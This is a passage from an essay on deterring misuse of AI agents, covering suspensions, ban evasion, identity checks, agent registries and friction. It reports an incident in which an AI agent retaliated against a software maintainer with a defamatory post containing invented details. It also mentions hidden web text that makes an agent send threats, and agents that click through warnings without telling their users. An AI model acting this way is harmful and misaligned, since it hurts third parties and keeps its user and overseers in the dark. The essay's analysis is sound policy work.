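In a 26-day experiment on Roblox, suspending people for an extra 23 hours after a first violation cut the repeat rate from 27% to about 25%. Roblox had to suspend about 55 people for the extra time to stop one of them from reoffending during the experiment. This fits the criminological evidence that more severe punishment adds little deterrence. The experiment does not show what effect suspension itself has, because everyone was suspended.

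It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from deterrence. Roblox counted offences from the start of each suspension, so the reduction includes any offences prevented only because users were locked out for longer. The extra 23 hours of suspension are about 4.6% of three weeks, more than the 3.1% reduction that remained by then. Lost playing time could therefore explain the whole effect at three weeks. However, total playing time did not fall measurably, perhaps because people used other accounts.

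There is good evidence that some suspended users got around their suspensions by using other accounts. If nobody could do this, reoffending would have been 100% lower among users still serving the longer suspension than among those whose shorter one had ended. It was only 33% lower in one experiment and 26% lower in the other. The researchers could see this because Roblox grouped accounts that it thought belonged to the same person. A company that counted each account separately would have recorded some of these people as reformed.

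*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) had a longer follow-up, but no random assignment. It tracked 6,026 active Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks and disruptive editing. In the main analysis, moderators blocked 38.5% of them again within six months, although the introduction gives 18%. Blocks of more than a day were no better than shorter ones at preventing another offence, but more editors left Wikipedia after them.

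That does not contradict the Roblox result. Wikipedia's moderators may block people for longer when they are more likely to offend again, which would hide any benefit of longer blocks. A study of 6,000 people could also easily miss an effect as small as the one at Roblox.

### Explanations and fairness

Explaining why a post was removed should help most when the user did not know the rule. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were given a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review, adds that longer explanations had a stronger effect and that a bot's explanation worked as well as a human moderator's. But moderators may give reasons more often to users who seem willing to listen, which could account for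 some of the difference.

Newer evidence suggests that long explanations do not work on every user. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), which analyzed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, found that reasoned explanations improved compliance only when people had broken a clear rule and could correct the mistake. After serious violations, elaborate messages increased resistance. Notices that appeared to come from an automated system sometimes worked better, possibly because people took them less personally. This study is also observational, but its results are consistent with the distinction between users who don't know the rules and users who break them deliberately.

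People may also obey rules more readily when they think the process is fair. Katsaros and colleagues found that Twitter users who felt fairly treated were less likely to reoffend, even after accounting for their earlier violations. The relationship was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived fairness was associated with a reoffending rate roughly two percentage points lower, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. People who already accept the rules may also be more inclined to call their enforcement fair.

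Katsaros and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment that provides better evidence. People who were told about the rules after Facebook removed their content were less likely to break them again than a randomly chosen group that received no message. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference cannot be explained by some people already being more inclined to cooperate.

On Wikipedia, blocked editors who apologised were less likely to offend again, and those who challenged the moderators were more likely to. Editors also did better when a moderator shortened their block, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Moderators mostly grant appeals to people who admit fault and promise to change, so they may have chosen people who would have behaved anyway. Still, an AI company would lose little by letting users explain themselves after a minor violation, and it might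 learn that its software had made a mistake.

### Persistent offenders

Penalties seem to work less well on people with long records. On Roblox, suspending people for a day instead of an hour reduced reoffending by 12.6% among those with no earlier violations, 9% among those with one to four, and 4.4% among those with five or more. Facebook's repeat offenders responded better, but they had only one recent earlier violation, so they were closer to Roblox's middle group than to its most frequent offenders.

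Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) have noticed the same problem. One said that many people stop after one violation and some education. Another described people whose behaviour gets steadily worse while the platform responds in the same way each time. One participant said, "Harm is usually a process, not an event". Strike systems count violations, but a company also needs to look at whether a person's violations are becoming more frequent or more serious.

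Even a suspension may not change a person's habits. *I'll be back* (2021) compared users' tweets from before their suspension with those from after Twitter restored their accounts and found a similar tone. Twitter may have restored some accounts because it had suspended them by mistake, and those users would have had no reason to change.

### Coming back under another name

Ban evasion means returning to a service under a new or borrowed account after a ban. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, identified 8,551 people or groups who had done this on Wikipedia. Half of them opened a new account within about five days. Moderators typically banned the new account after three and a half days, compared with 18 days for the original, but in 31.8% of cases the new account lasted longer.

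The earlier formula for a banned scammer, R / (D + R), gives a rough estimate of how much activity the bans prevented. With Wikipedia's median times to return (R) and to detection (D), the result is 4.8 / (3.5 + 4.8), or about 58%. The true share is probably lower, because the formula assumes a constant rate of activity and the new accounts made more edits per day than the old ones.

The figure would be even lower if the study had included people nobody caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. The study also doesn't show what share of banned users come back, because it began with people already known to have returned.

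The evaders who lasted longest swore less and chose usernames less like their old ones, but they often edited the same pages. A statistical model used such similarities to detect returning users after three edits. Given one returning account and one innocent account, it ranked the returning one more suspicious about 85% of the time. Returning users are a tiny minority of new accounts, so a company should have a person review the accounts the model flags instead of banning them automatically.

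Some people move to another site after a ban. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that 15.6% of the active users in its sample posted nothing on Reddit in the next seven months. In 14 of the 15 communities studied, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Average toxicity on Reddit could therefore fall without anyone's behaviour improving, and some of those who left may have continued elsewhere.

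Studies have reached different conclusions about people who stayed on Reddit after earlier bans. *To Act or React* (2019) found that they moved to other hateful communities and were no less offensive. An earlier study that Gleason and colleagues cite found that accounts still active after Reddit closed several communities cut their use of hate speech by 80%. The studies used different measures, and a person can stop using particular hateful words and still be offensive.

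Banning someone from a platform can reduce harm even if they move to another one and don't change. Niverthi and colleagues cite research on people who joined Gab, a smaller social network, after Twitter banned them. They became more active there but lost much of their audience. But a harasser who uses an AI model to write emails can switch to another model and still reach the same victim.

### From posts to agents' actions

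People on social platforms often have a reputation to protect, and a YouTube creator who loses an account may lose subscribers who took years to find. An AI agent's user may have no audience, so losing the account would matter less. Other people can also see a hateful tweet and report it, but an agent's messages may be visible only to the recipients, so fewer people could report the misuse.

Strike systems also depend on one company seeing the same person offend repeatedly. In the earlier furniture scam, the marketplace might see the first messages, a messaging app the later conversation, and a web host the fake payment page, so each could treat the user as a first offender. The AI company might see all the instructions but not know which sellers had lost money.

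Agents also make violations harder to count. If an agent sends 60 abusive emails before anyone complains, one strike per email would close the account before the user received a warning, while one strike for the whole batch would treat 60 emails the same as one. A fairer system might give one strike per warning, add more if the agent continues after the user has read the warning, and allow immediate suspension when the harm is serious.

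The user also has to receive the warning. Roblox makes people acknowledge a suspension notice before they can play again, but an agent that manages an account could click through such a notice without telling the user. An AI company could pause the agent and require the user to respond through a channel the agent cannot control, such as a code sent to the user's phone.

AI companies could measure the effect of their warnings much as the Facebook researchers did. Their software already flags suspicious conversations. If it scores each conversation and warns the user when the score passes a fixed threshold, researchers could compare people just above and just below the threshold without withholding any warnings. They would need to group accounts by person, as Roblox did. They would also need to count later complaints from victims as well as later flags, because a user who avoided flags by wording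 his instructions more carefully would otherwise appear to have stopped misusing the software.

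## Tying an agent to a responsible person

In February 2026, an AI agent posting as MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human contributor who can show that they understand the new code. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the post included invented details.

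The agent's user came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh's follow-up post, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes what the user told him. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. Its task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When it reported comments from other people, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the user directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent.

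The user had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. After the attack, the user left the agent running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the user's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Nobody appears to have publicly named the user since. In a March 2026 interview with Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that identifying the person would take a subpoena to GitHub, which hosts the code, then one to Google over an email address, and perhaps more. He also doubted that the post was libellous, so he might not have won a lawsuit even if he had known who the user was. But if the name had been public, other projects could have refused that person's next agent.

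### From action to agent, and from agent to person

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that legal responsibility for an agent's acts depends on connecting the harmful action to a particular agent, and that agent to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. In the matplotlib case, anyone could connect the post to the agent, which used one GitHub account and described itself as an AI. But they could trace the agent's user only as far as an email address.

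A judge needs both links to make a costs order, because the order has to name someone. A prosecutor needs them too, and must prove the connection beyond reasonable doubt. An AI company can close an account without knowing who owns it, but to keep the owner out it has to recognise when the same person opens a new account.

The links also affect deterrence. In the earlier formula, p was the chance of detection and punishment. Part of it can be broken down as

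p = v × a × b,

where v is the chance that someone notices the harm, a is the chance of then tracing it to an agent, and b is the chance of tracing that agent to a person. With invented values of 90%, 80% and 10%, p is 7.2%. A $3,000 penalty then has an expected cost of $216, so misuse that brings in $500 still pays. Doubling the penalty would not change that. Raising b to 90% would increase the expected cost to $1,944.

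### Identity checks on accounts

The simplest way to connect an agent to a person is to ask for identification when someone uses the underlying model. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic began asking some Claude users for it in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a check may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons.

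The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal, and says it does not use them to train its models. The information can include the document number, date of birth and a template of the user's facial geometry, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

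Most users will probably never face a check. An Anthropic spokesperson said in June that the requirement applied to a "small subset" of users whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations but not banned, and that it gave them a way to keep their access (The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026)). July's privacy policy changes cover only consumer accounts (Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026)). Organisations may face a separate check of their legal name, address and registration number. That would identify the start-up in the earlier debt-collection example, but not the customer who used its agent to threaten people.

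A user who passes verification can still be banned. An apparently earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed four grounds for a ban after verification: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. The newer wording gives banned users less information about why they lost their accounts, mentioning only "a variety of reasons", including repeated violations of the usage policy or terms.

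The identity check could make bans much harder to evade, but only if Anthropic compares each new document with those of people it has banned. Otherwise, someone could verify a second account with the same passport. Anthropic does not say whether it makes this comparison. Because it checks so few accounts, a banned person can also open another and hope not to be flagged. Checking every account would prevent this, but it would mean collecting passports from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

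An identity check would not have solved Shambaugh's problem either. A blog post does not show which model wrote it, so he would not have known which company to ask. Even if one company had a copy of the user's passport, it would have needed to match its records to the GitHub account.

Identity checks can also shut out legitimate users. In October 2026 several Russian passport holders said they had lost access to Claude after verifying their identity. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules do not forbid Russian citizens from using Claude. But the company had not publicly addressed the complaints, so these users could not tell whether they had broken a rule.

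### A cryptographic link between user and agent

A company's account records help only the company that holds them. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part system, BAID, that would let anyone dealing with an agent check its link to a responsible person.

The user first stores a biometric template, such as a record of their face, in the agent's settings. The agent then checks anyone who tries to operate it against the template, so a thief cannot simply take it over.

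The user then registers on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single organisation controls. An approved institution confirms that the user is a real person, and cryptography lets the user prove this without publishing their name. The user also registers the agent, which creates a public entry linking the agent to the user.

Finally, the agent proves that it is running the program its user registered. The system calculates a value called a commitment from the program's code, and in practice changing the code changes the commitment. When the agent deals with a shop, for example, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that a program with the registered commitment produced the result. This kind of proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The agent also sends a credential showing what its user has allowed it to do.

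The proof is tied to the registered program, while an ordinary digital key shows only that someone has the key. A thief could use a stolen key with a different program, but could not use that program to produce a valid proof. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. Producing one generally takes far more computing power than checking it, which could matter for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

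The proof is little help in predicting whether the agent will behave well, because the same program can act very differently after reading a different email or web page. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that described its personality, which included an instruction not to "stand down". If the commitment covered a file like that, every edit would require a new registration, but leaving the file out would omit something that may have helped cause the attack.

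BAID also leaves open who would name the user. A victim could find the user's public entry but would probably need a court order to make the approved institution reveal the user's name. A harasser would have no reason to register unless websites and email services refused to deal with unregistered agents.

### China's split-knowledge system

He et al. describe a national system in China that keeps users' identities separate from records of which agents they have. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds the identities. The State Information Center, a public institution under the government's economic planning agency, holds the agent records.

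A person goes through the system in this order:

1. The person opens the State Information Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's identity service for a face check.
2. The ministry confirms that the person is real and gives the Center a reference number. The same person has a different number for every other organisation, so organisations cannot use it to compare records.
3. The Center gives the person a digital identity without learning their name.
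4. The person installs the Center's connector on their own computer, phone or cloud server and registers a cryptographic key for each agent. The Center issues a credential tying that key to the person's digital identity.
5. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it shows proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. The service keeps a record of the proof but does not learn who that is.

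To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to look up the name that matches it. Only the authority sees both the agent and the name, so a hacker or a corrupt official at one agency would get one or the other and could not link them.

The proof shown with each action links that action to an agent, but only if the action goes through a participating service. If an agent sends abuse through an ordinary email account, investigators must rely on conventional evidence. When an agent creates helper agents that share its connector and key, the signature doesn't show which of them acted. This may not matter for holding the person responsible, because all of them can be traced to the same person.

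One weakness of the system is that a website can ban an agent but not its user, who can register another agent without being recognised. He et al. acknowledge that businesses therefore cannot detect repeat offenders. The State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once, and services will reject the agents the next time they show their credentials. But it is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, and the rules on who may ask and how a person can appeal are not settled.

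He and his colleagues wrote before the system's public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether the system opened on schedule. They give no figures on use, misuse or tracing, but they plan to publish the number of traces after launch. They have promised not to treat a low number as proof of success, since it could also mean that few people use the system or that it is too new to have attracted serious misuse. Several of them work for the institutions that run the system, and no outsider can reproduce their results.

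Registration is voluntary under current Chinese law. The pressure to register will therefore depend on how many services refuse agents without a credential.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

A company can enforce a ban without knowing a person's name, as long as it can tell when a new account belongs to someone it has already banned. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and more than two dozen colleagues described "personhood credentials" that could make this possible. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person no more than one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are or letting websites compare their activity.

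One way to build this uses a secret number k on the person's phone and a public label s for each website. The phone calculates a code

n = H(k, s),

where H is a hash function, which always turns the same inputs into the same output but is practically impossible to reverse. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the code came from a genuine credential. If the person opens a second account on the same website, the code is the same, so a ban can follow them. On another website, s is different and so is the code, which means the two sites cannot match their records.

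This could make a banned user take much longer to return. In the earlier scam example, a company that took ten days to detect each account prevented only 9% of messages if the scammer came back after one day. If the scammer needed 30 days to find another person's credential, bans would prevent 75%.

The protection weakens when a website accepts several issuers. Someone with credentials from five of them could open five accounts, and so return four times after a ban. Issuers must also replace credentials lost with a phone without letting banned people open new accounts. And people can sell their credentials. In 2023, people in China were reportedly paying about $30 for access to accounts verified by World, a company that scans people's irises and had verified more than 10 million people by early 2025. In the earlier example, a user lost $40 worth of time when a company closed an account, and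 having to buy a $30 credential would raise that loss to only $70.

A personhood credential also makes a mistaken ban much harder to escape. Anthropic reversed 11% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. If bans like these were permanently tied to a person's credential, one software error could exclude that person for life. A company could reduce the damage by letting most bans expire and having a person review the rest.

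China's system helps a court identify someone but does not let a website recognise a returning offender. Personhood credentials make that recognition possible, but they do not help a court find out who the person is.

| Design | Link from action to agent | Who can name the person | Can a service recognise a banned person who returns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity checks | The company's own account records | Anthropic, through Persona | Only if it compares documents |
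| BAID | Proof that the registered program ran | Probably the institution that verified the person | Yes, if each person can register only once |
| China's system | Proof shown with each action at participating services | A legal authority that compels both agencies | No, but the registry can cut off all of a person's agents |
| Personhood credential | None, unless the agent shows the credential | Nobody, in the basic design | Yes, until the person gets another credential |

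A court could use a personhood credential to identify someone if the issuer kept a way to trace the code back to its holder, but that would remove the anonymity that makes the credential attractive.

### South Korea's real-name rule

None of these designs comes with evidence that identification makes people behave better. The best-known test of that idea took place in South Korea. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, usually with a national registration number. People could still post under a nickname, so the rule made them traceable without naming them in public, much as China's system would do for users of agents. In 2009 South Korea extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

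According to government figures, malicious comments made up 15.8% of the total shortly before the rule, 13.9% shortly after, and 13.0% in 2008, a relative fall of about 18% over the whole period. But the figures have no comparison group, and classifying a comment as "malicious" takes judgment. Many Korean sites had already asked for registration numbers at sign-up, so the rule may have changed less than it seemed to.

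In a 2012 study, Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti compared comments from before and after the rule and found that swearing and other abusive expressions fell by as much as 30% overall. The reduction came mainly from people who posted only one or two comments, while those who posted most often showed no clear change. This is discouraging for efforts to deter repeated misuse, although frequent commenters are not necessarily frequent abusers. The result also fits the pattern on Roblox, where longer suspensions had the smallest effect on people with the longest records.

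The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no meaningful drop in illegal posts and noted that Korean users had moved to foreign websites that did not have to comply. YouTube had disabled uploads and comments on its Korean site in 2009 to avoid verifying users, but they could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings. A country that required identification for AI agents would face the same problem if people could use a foreign service or a downloaded model.

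Another study suggests that using a real name does not always restrain people. Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed 532,197 comments on German online petitions, where people could choose whether to show their names. Those who used their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous, likely because many were attacking politicians or companies for causes they were proud to support. Since people had a choice, the study does not show what would happen if a website required real names. But someone who feels justified may not mind being identified, and a user who uses an agent against a landlord or a former employer may feel the same way.

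The Korean rule raised b in the formula, the chance of connecting a comment to a person once someone had started to investigate, but it did not make anyone more likely to investigate. If police and victims rarely investigate, p stays low. Identification should therefore have more effect where a complaint quickly leads to some response, even a warning.

### Signed phone calls

American phone companies have tried something closer to signing an agent's actions. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call can check the signature and warn the person receiving it. The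 FCC required large phone companies to use the system on their internet-based networks from 30 June 2021.

Since then, the two main measures of unwanted calls have moved in opposite directions. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that robocalls to Americans rose about 5%, from about 50.5 billion in 2021 to 52.8 billion in 2024. Robocall complaints to the FTC fell from 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024.

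YouMail's total includes lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen while the total grew. Complaints may have fallen because there were fewer scam calls, phones blocked more of them, or people stopped reporting them. The FCC also ordered phone companies to block some large operations during those years, including the car warranty calls described earlier. No one can tell from these figures how much of the drop in complaints came from signatures.

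The system also had large gaps because older parts of the phone network cannot carry signatures. According to TransNexus, which sells software to phone companies, only about 40% of calls arrived with a signature in 2024. The American figures are therefore a realistic guide to partial adoption but a poor test of a complete system. Agent identity would probably have similar gaps for years, since many websites would still accept agents without credentials.

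A signature is also only as reliable as the company that signs. Lingo Telecom gave the highest rating to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, although they displayed a phone number that belonged to someone else. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance instead of checking. The signature still helped investigators by showing which company had let the calls into the network, so regulators could act against a business with a fixed address and something to lose.

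For agents, that suggests holding credential issuers liable for careless identity checks. An issuer that had to pay whenever it vouched for a false identity would have a strong reason to check carefully, and would be much less likely than an individual user to be judgment-proof.

### Front people and stolen identities

An agent can be reliably traced to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect some users to use payment, pressure or deception to get someone else to register their agents. Tracing would then work as designed but lead to the person who registered the agent, who may have no money and know nothing about the misuse.

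China's system makes it easier to register agents through a front person, because that person can register any number of them after a single face check. Repeating the check for every agent would make this harder, but it would also burden honest people who run many agents. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat it when someone registers an unusual number of agents or when one of their agents attracts complaints.

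Markets for verified accounts show how much protection a check provides. In a 2014 study, Kurt Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. Sellers avoided the cost of verification by using free internet phone numbers, and the price of accounts fell by 30–40%. The decline lasted until Google penalised verifications from the phone companies that sellers used most. Protection therefore depends partly on the price of an account, which falls when sellers find a shortcut and rises when the company closes it. A price of a few dollars may stop a teenager with a grudge, but it won't stop a scammer who earns hundreds from each account.

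People can also use stolen identities. In 2011 hackers took the personal details of about 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the South Korean portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The registration numbers among them could let someone else pass a real-name check. A live face scan is harder to fool than a check that only asks for a number, but the images it requires are also worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor.

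Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and then dropped it after users objected, The Next Web reports. In a separate incident, about 2,500 Persona files were accessible online, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Leaks of facial data are hard to remedy because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Illinois law allows penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation against companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, which gives them a reason to collect less of it.

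Even a genuine link between an agent and its owner can point to an innocent person. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to send threats, and someone's agent obeys. The agent's signature will correctly show where the threats came from, but the owner did not want them and may not have known about them. A court would still need evidence of what the owner asked for and whether they supervised the agent properly. He et al. accept in principle that the person the law can definitely identify is not always the person responsible.

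### Anonymity and state access

Many people have good reasons not to give their names to the services their agents deal with. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may want an agent to look for a flat without revealing their name. An employee may use one to ask a regulator anonymously about their employer's conduct. Some public bodies already require a name, for example for requests under Britain's freedom of information law. A general requirement to identify the person behind every agent would extend this practice to far more of daily life.

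China's system protects people from businesses, but much less from the government. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can order them to hand over their records. No technical barrier stops an improper request. The person does not learn of the trace. Each agency logs only its own step, so no independent body can currently combine the logs to check for abuse. The State Information Center can also see that a group of agents belongs to the same person, so it can build a profile of that person even without a name.

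He and colleagues describe all these weaknesses themselves and compare the system with two alternatives. Under the European Union's digital identity wallet, people hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal. That gives them the most control, but a user who has caused harm can refuse to identify themselves. In a threshold system, several organisations each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a trace requires enough of them to agree, say three out of five. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. However, governments would probably choose the organisations, and a legitimate trace could fail if too few were available.

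They use a test to choose between the designs: whether people in a given country have more to fear from companies or from the state. They advise against any system that lets the state trace people if courts cannot restrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China passes that test. Readers have good reason to want an independent answer, given who built and runs the system.

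China's system also disadvantages victims, because a person harmed by an agent can find out who was responsible only by persuading a legal authority to begin a trace. Someone like Shambaugh, who doubts that he has a legal claim, would probably never find out. A registry could offer a lesser remedy by passing the victim's complaint to the user without identifying either side. That might be enough if the user had not realised the agent was causing harm.

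### Whether naming the human is enough

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) agrees that the law must be able to link every agent's actions to a human, and calls this link "thin" identity. It argues that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to identify each agent as a separate actor with stable goals.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and calls on agents from several other companies, and one of them connects his house to a defence contractor's network. Punishing the man would do little to change how such agents behave, because he only tapped "Yes"; he did not decide to make that connection and could hardly have foreseen it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must also give agents themselves something to lose, which requires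 identifying the agent to penalise.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate linking the action to the company and its human owners. Because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to guard the company's assets, avoid conduct that leads to damages, and share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. Badly run A-corps would lose their money and disappear.

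Those who would hold people accountable for their agents' actions have a strong argument. Lin and colleagues argue that agents have no legal status and that the law already attributes their actions to the people they act for. He and colleagues hold that a victim has a remedy only if an agent can be reliably traced to a legal person. On this view, letting several helper agents share one signature does little harm, since the same person answers for all of them. Arbel and colleagues see the shared signature as a problem because a penalty might fall on the wrong agent and deter nothing.

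The disagreement depends partly on how agents respond to penalties. An A-corp deters only if the agents running it plan ahead and protect its money, which nobody has tested with real companies. The disagreement also depends on how often agents cause harm that their users could not have prevented. In the matplotlib case, the user chose to let the agent publish without review and left it running for six days after the attack. Knowing the user's name would have been enough to direct a warning or a ban at them.

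An A-corp could also bring back the judgment-proof problem. If a user could put $400 into one and let it run a scam, a victim might recover no more than $400. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, which covers a deliberate scammer if the owner is genuine and has money. For other cases, a minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance would help. This requirement would burden ordinary people less than the same rule for every user of an AI tool, because it would apply only to those who set up an A-corp.

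## Friction in AI tools and at the receiving end

Friction is any added step, delay, check or price that makes an action harder without forbidding it. Fines, bans and identity checks all depend on somebody noticing the misuse and responding to it, whereas friction takes effect before then. It can therefore slow down people who have no money to lose and don't expect to be caught.

In the deterrence model, friction adds a cost c to each act, so misuse pays when

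G > c + p × q × S.

The user pays c every time but pays the penalty S only if someone detects the act (p) and collects the money (q). Suppose a scammer's agent messages 1,000 strangers and earns an average of 50 cents from each. A charge of 60 cents a message would make the campaign lose money even if nobody caught the scammer. An honest person who wrote to three sellers would pay $1.80.

Agents have made some kinds of friction nearly useless. An agent can fill in a long form in seconds, and software can solve many of the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. Charges, limits per person and steps that need the user's own attention are still obstacles. Friction can also work by informing people. Someone who does not know that chatbots invent court cases may stop at a warning, even though clicking past it would take one second.

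### Questions and confirmations before an action

A lawyer slows a client down by asking awkward questions, such as whether the client has already signed away the claim, but chatbots often skip them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI models filled in missing facts without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. It also cites a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at withholding an answer when they should. Both results date from 2025, and newer models may ask more often. The problem mainly affects people without lawyers, who are the most likely to omit a fact because they do not know it matters.

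A tool can also ask for confirmation before it does something that affects other people. The tenant whose agent sent 60 emails to his landlord's employer might have stopped it if the tool had first shown him how many emails it would send and to whom. If he had pressed "continue", he could no longer have argued that nobody could have foreseen the emails. Confirmation can therefore prevent some harm and make a later penalty easier to justify.

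A rate limit can work even if the user reads nothing. An agent could pause after the fifth message to the same organisation in a day, a limit few honest users would reach. A determined harasser could spread the messages over several accounts, but each account would take time to set up.

The best evidence on prompts before an action comes from Twitter. In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico tested a message that asked people to reconsider a reply when software judged it offensive. People posted 69% of those replies unchanged, revised 22% and abandoned 9%. The group that received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. That reduction is much smaller than the share of prompted replies people changed, partly because many revised replies were still offensive.

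Twitter also reported that people in the prompted group were 4% less likely to write a second offensive reply and 20% less likely to write five or more. The larger drop in frequent repetition is encouraging, since longer suspensions on Roblox had the least effect on people with the longest records. But someone who writes five offensive replies sees the prompt several times, so that drop may come from the repeated interruptions and might disappear if Twitter turned the prompt off.

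Warnings have also reached people looking for illegal material. From 2022, the pornography site Pornhub showed British users a warning and a chatbot when they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse. The chatbot offered to connect them to a confidential helpline. Researchers led by the University of Tasmania found that 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning included no second search of that kind. The evaluation had no control group. Some people may have typed an ambiguous word by accident, and others may have continued on another site.

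Jeremy Prichard and colleagues ran a separate experiment that did have a control group. They advertised a fake website offering pornography with performers who looked very young, and showed a warning to a random selection of the men who clicked the ad. Men who saw the warning were less likely to try to enter the site than men who didn't. This supports the idea that a well-timed warning can stop some people who have already started to act, though the experiment could not track what they did elsewhere.

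### Warnings people no longer read

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. Firefox required more steps to continue, and it showed fewer repeat warnings because it saved users' earlier choices. The comparison suggests that a rare and slightly inconvenient warning gets more attention than a frequent one, although it was not an experiment and different people choose different browsers.

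Agents create the same problem because they can ask for permission dozens of times an hour. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked, rather than stopped watching it. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually undo, but it works badly for a threatening email, which the sender usually can't take back.

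A good design would therefore save confirmations for actions that affect outsiders or cannot be reversed, and would ask once about a batch of 60 actions rather than once about each. Varying how a warning looks may also help. In a three-week field experiment, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people heeded phone permission warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing appearance.

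None of this helps when users do not want to know what their agent is doing. The person behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh told it to respond to comments without asking. If a company lets users turn off every confirmation with one sentence, the users who most need supervision can do it too.

### Automatic citation checks

A tool could check the citations itself, which would save careless users the work they are trying to avoid. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems can do this, using 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from real appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of these, including nonexistent cases, real citations attached to the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what a court had decided. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of real cases, and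 most of the summaries were wrong.

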